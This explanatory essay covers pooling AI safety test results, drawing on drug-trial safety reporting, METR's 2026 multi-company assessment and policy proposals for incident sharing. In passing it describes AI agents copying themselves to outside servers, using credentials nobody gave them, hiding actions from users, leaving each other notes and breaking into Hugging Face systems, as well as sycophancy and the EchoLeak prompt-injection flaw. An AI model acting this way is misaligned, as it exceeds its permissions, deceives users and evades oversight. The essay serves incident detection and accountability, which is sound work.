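Pooling runs makes sense only if they measure the same thing. Suppose 150 of the 2,000 runs were long sessions and all three failures happened in them. The failure rate is then 2 percent in long sessions, with an interval from about 0.4 to 5.7 percent, and zero in the rest. If 30 percent of customers' sessions are long, the company should expect failures in about 0.6 percent of all sessions. That is four times the pooled rate and above the top of its interval. The interval accounts for chance variation in the tests but not for differences between the tests and real use.

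A total can even reverse a comparison. In this example, testers gave the new version of a model mostly short tasks:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 4 in 2,000 (0.20%) | 20 in 2,000 (1.00%) | 24 in 4,000 (0.60%) |
| New version | 9 in 3,600 (0.25%) | 6 in 400 (1.50%) | 15 in 4,000 (0.38%) |

The new version fails more often on both kinds of task, yet its total looks better. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

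Differences in model versions, safeguards and definitions cause similar problems. If team A tested this week's model with its safeguards on, and team D tested last month's with them off, their combined rate doesn't apply to any system the company plans to release. If team A counts only successful logins while team D also counts attempts, the total mixes two behaviours.

Repeated runs of the same prompt add less information than the same number of independent runs, just as judges with similar errors count as fewer votes. If the 2,000 runs were 200 prompts repeated ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same prompt, they would be equivalent to only about 364 independent runs by the same formula.

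Two teams may also record the same incident. If B and D share a server and both logged the same failed session, the true count is two failures in 1,999 runs. Because there are so few failures, removing that one duplicate lowers the rate by a third, from 0.15 to 0.10 percent.

### Separate rates that inform each other

Stratifying means estimating a rate separately for each group of similar runs, then weighting the groups by how common they are in real use. If 80 percent of customers' tasks are short, the old version's expected failure rate is (0.8 × 0.20) + (0.2 × 1.00) = 0.36 percent. The new version's is 0.50 percent, so the comparison now correctly shows that the new version fails more often.

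Stratifying soon makes the groups tiny. Two model versions, five kinds of task, two safeguard settings and five languages make 100 groups, so 2,000 runs split evenly leave 20 in each. Twenty clean runs in a group can't rule out a failure rate of 17 percent.

A hierarchical model is a compromise between one total and many separate rates. It assumes that the groups' true rates differ but are probably similar, so each group's estimate moves some of the way towards the others. A simplified version gives each of the four teams an imaginary 1,000 earlier runs at the pooled rate of 0.15 percent, or 1.5 failures:

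estimated rate = (failures + 1.5) / (runs + 1,000).

Team A's estimate rises from zero to 0.11 percent, because other teams have seen the failure. Team D's falls from 0.29 to 0.21 percent, because two failures in 700 runs could partly be bad luck. The estimate for a team with far more runs would change less.

The figure of 1,000 imaginary runs is an assumption. With 100 instead, A's estimate would be 0.03 percent and D's 0.27 percent. A full analysis would estimate this number from how much the teams' results differ, but three failures are too few to estimate it precisely. The model can also understate the risk if team D has found a truly dangerous condition, because it pulls D's estimate towards the other teams' lower ones. Reviewers should therefore see the separate counts as well as the combined estimate.

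### How drug companies pool safety data

Drug companies run trials at many hospitals, and each hospital may see only one bad reaction. The US rule in eCFR's *IND safety reporting* requires sponsors, the companies or people responsible for testing a drug, to review safety information from every source, including other people's studies and reports from foreign regulators.

Sponsors must report some kinds of serious, unexpected events after fewer cases than others. The last column of the table below gives possible counterparts in AI testing.

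| Event in a drug trial | Evidence that can trigger a report | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, such as liver injury | A single case | An agent copies itself to an outside server |
| Uncommon in these patients and not usually associated with drugs, such as a torn tendon | One or more cases | An agent uses a password nobody gave it |
| Common in these patients anyway | A higher rate in the treated group than in a comparison group | A model flatters its users |

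The last row resembles the GPT-4o update. One flattering reply would have proved little, because earlier versions presumably flattered people sometimes too. Detecting a change required comparing how often each version flattered people.

Sponsors must also report a clinically important rise in the rate of a known serious reaction, and any pooled analysis that suggests a significant risk, even if someone else did the analysis. Each report must identify all earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new case in light of them. The sponsor sends it to the FDA and to every investigator testing the drug, so a doctor who has seen one odd case can learn about the others.

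The deadline is 15 calendar days after the sponsor decides that the information qualifies, or seven days after it first hears of an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening. AI companies would need shorter deadlines for dangerous agents. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July 2026, and its agents were inside parts of Hugging Face's systems four days later.

The rule requires pooling but doesn't explain how. According to DIA Global Forum's *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide*, international guidance has required companies to report rising rates since 1995 but has left the technical details to them. In a 2015 draft, the FDA recommended a safety assessment committee for companies with several studies of one drug, along with comparisons of event rates across treatment groups. It later withdrew the draft. RAPS's *FDA releases new draft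 guidance on sponsor role for safety reporting requirements* reports that sponsors "have flexibility" in choosing who does this work. The final guidance, FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025), includes recommendations on the two parts of the rule that need combined data.

A data monitoring committee often pools the results within a single clinical trial. Its members are doctors and statisticians who don't run the trial, but who see the results for each treatment group while it continues and can recommend stopping it. The doctors who treat the patients usually don't know who received the drug, so this knowledge can't influence how they judge symptoms. An AI company could do the same by letting a small group see the combined counts while testers keep judging transcripts without knowing what other teams have found.

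These committees also have to account for checking the data repeatedly. If someone checks accumulating results five times at equal intervals and raises an alarm whenever the results are significant at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. Committees therefore often require stronger evidence at the early checks. An AI company that recalculates its pooled rate every week needs a similar rule, or it will eventually raise a false alarm.

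### The dispute over rosiglitazone

In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled dozens of trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. Most of the trials had recorded very few heart attacks, but together they suggested that the drug increased the risk. Their method left out trials in which nobody had a heart attack. Other researchers reanalysed the data with methods that kept those trials, and argued that the increase was uncertain.

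Whether clean trials matter depends on whether you compare risks by their ratio or their difference. Suppose that in the trials with heart attacks, 6 of 1,000 patients on a drug had one, compared with 3 of 1,000 patients who didn't take it. If several clean trials, in which nobody had a heart attack, add 4,000 patients to each group, the risk on the drug is still twice as high, but the number of extra heart attacks falls from 3 per 1,000 patients to 0.6.

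Including clean trials in a ratio can also create a false result. Zero divided by zero has no value, so analysts sometimes add half an event to each group. If 1,000 patients took the drug and 500 didn't, the rates become 0.5/1,000 and 0.5/500, and the drug appears to halve the risk even though neither group had an event.

AI companies face the same choice. They need to count every run without a failure if they want to estimate how many incidents customers will have. But a team that saw no failures in either the old version or the new one tells them little about whether the new version fails more often. The analyst should choose the method before seeing the results, because with so few events the method can determine the answer.

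The FDA restricted rosiglitazone, then lifted most of the restrictions after outside researchers re-examined a large trial. The pooled result had been a good reason to investigate, but it did not prove harm.

### A common register of evidence

None of these calculations is possible if each team keeps its own notes. A common register would give every observation the same fields. Here is what team D might enter:

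| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | Snapshot of 3 June, safeguards version 12 | Keeps different systems apart |
| Conditions | Agent with a browser and a code tool, session longer than four hours | Shows what the failures have in common |
| Attempts, including clean ones | 2 failures in 700 runs, from 350 prompts | Makes it possible to calculate a rate |
| Transcript | The complete log and session numbers | Lets others judge, and exposes duplicates |
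| Severity | The agent logged in and read one file, and didn't tell the user | Separates trivial failures from serious ones |
| Observer | The tester's name and team | Tells others whom to ask |
| Similar reports | Team B's entry of 28 May | Connects isolated cases |
| Owner | The head of agent security, answer due in two days | Makes one person responsible for a reply |

Test software should record the clean runs automatically, because people won't file a separate form for each of 1,997 runs in which nothing happened. The owner's answer should meet the same standard as an answer in the discussion log.

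*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also proposes several of these fields. It recommends recording the exact model and system version, so that investigators can combine incidents from the same system, and settings such as the random seed, so that they can try to reproduce an incident. Developers would also keep a change log for each version and details of every tool the agent used.

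A bare description of an incident often can't show its cause. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. It isn't clear from public accounts whether the system failed to tell the hidden instructions from the user's own, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those failures may need different fixes. The model's written reasoning would help distinguish them, although such reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

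Complete logs may contain private data, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted versions in incident reports and keeping the originals for investigators. They note that in 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer when it detected violations. If a company kept internal test logs for only 30 days, it could delete the evidence behind a register entry before anyone needed it. At OpenAI, about 32 days passed between the first known sighting of the agents' message board and the alert that led responders to it again. A company should therefore keep the full log of any session in the register until the owner closes the entry, and preferably longer.

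Links between entries can be wrong too. Ezell and colleagues give an example from earlier research in which two accidents involve the same self-driving vehicle and similar harm, but one followed unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. Grouping them under a coarse category such as "collision" would hide that they need different repairs. Linking similar entries is safer than merging them.

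A register would have helped OpenAI in July 2026 only if the May team had used it and someone had read the entry before the tests restarted.

### METR's exercise with four companies

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a plan to pool evidence across companies by assessing each developer as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and combining the results into public assessments of the industry. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

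Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

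METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also collected incidents in which agents had overstepped their limits or behaved deceptively, drawing on public documents, private reports from the companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. METR rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and on what it did to avoid detection. Ratings like these make incidents from different companies easier to compare. However, because the incidents aren't drawn from a common set of attempts, they can show what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

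Any company could leave the exercise silently before it approved the release of its information. This could bias a pooled result badly. If three companies each had 1 failure in 10,000 runs and a fourth had 12, the total would be 15 in 40,000, or about 0.04 percent. If the fourth left, the total would be 3 in 30,000, or 0.01 percent, and readers wouldn't know a company's results were missing. METR lists four participants, but under these terms the public can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew.

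The companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and acknowledged that this was subjective. METR also said that, because it needed good relations with the companies, it objected to relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It still stood by its conclusions, but said it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

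METR's later terms with Anthropic are stricter in some respects. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and that METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the hidden text. Evaluators with the lowest of Anthropic's three planned levels of access still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

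For its separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such a table shows readers where the gaps are, but they can't tell from it whether they would have interpreted the missing evidence as METR did. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### Is sharing between companies worth the risk?

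Pooling test results across companies has a different benefit from pooling them within one company. If four companies each ran 2,000 tests with no failures, each could put an upper limit of about 0.18 percent on its own model's failure rate. Combining the 8,000 tests would lower that limit to 0.05 percent only if all four models failed at the same rate, which there is little reason to expect.

Companies gain more from sharing warnings about kinds of failure than from pooling scores. A developer that learns that a rival's agents have been leaving each other notes can search its own logs for the same behaviour that day. If several companies ran the same test, a hierarchical statistical model could also use their results to estimate a starting rate for a new AI model. But Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and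 that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the existing benchmarks. Pooling such scores would make them look more reliable than they are.

Companies may reasonably want to keep some test evidence secret. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. A transcript that shows how to break into a server is dangerous to circulate, but a report that an agent used a forbidden credential in 3 of 2,000 runs reveals much less. Companies could exchange counts and short descriptions and let a trusted evaluator hold the transcripts.

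However, a company that decides what to share can also hide embarrassing information. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall) describes four ways firms can obscure risks: they can influence which research people do, control who sees the results, shape how much others trust those results, and avoid acknowledging the risk. A shared register deals mainly with who sees the results, and it can't include tests that a company chose not to run.

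Lawyers may also discourage written records, because a register could help someone who sues the company. The drug rule partly addresses this fear, because a safety report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused harm, and the sponsor may deny that it did. Ezell and Bucknall's policy options include changes to liability rules, wider legal privileges, limits on confidentiality, and protection for people who report risks. However, too much legal protection could prevent injured people from finding out what the company knew.

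Competition law is another obstacle, although the companies disagree about how large it is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow exemption so that rivals can coordinate on safety, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, says the current talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't need one. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an effort to pass such an exemption as part of the annual defence bill.

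Opponents worry that an antitrust exemption would protect the largest companies from competition, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) is about an agreement to slow development. The objection is much stronger against such an agreement than against an exchange of failure reports. A law could let rivals exchange these reports without letting them agree on prices or launch dates.

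Other proposals would send reports to a government or let companies test each other's models:

- In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A voluntary system is easier to start, but the companies with the worst incidents have the most reason to stay out.
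- OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed a formal process for disclosing significant incidents to the government, as Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* reports.
- The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Its definition of "serious" matters a great deal, because a single odd test result may fall below it even when several companies have seen the same thing.
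- OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating an agreement in September 2026 to test each other's commercial models. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reports that neither would keep the data it obtained. Unless the agreement lets them keep at least the counts and the test conditions, neither could add the results to a later pool.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could start by agreeing on what counts as a failure and which test conditions to record. The companies could do this without revealing how they train their models.
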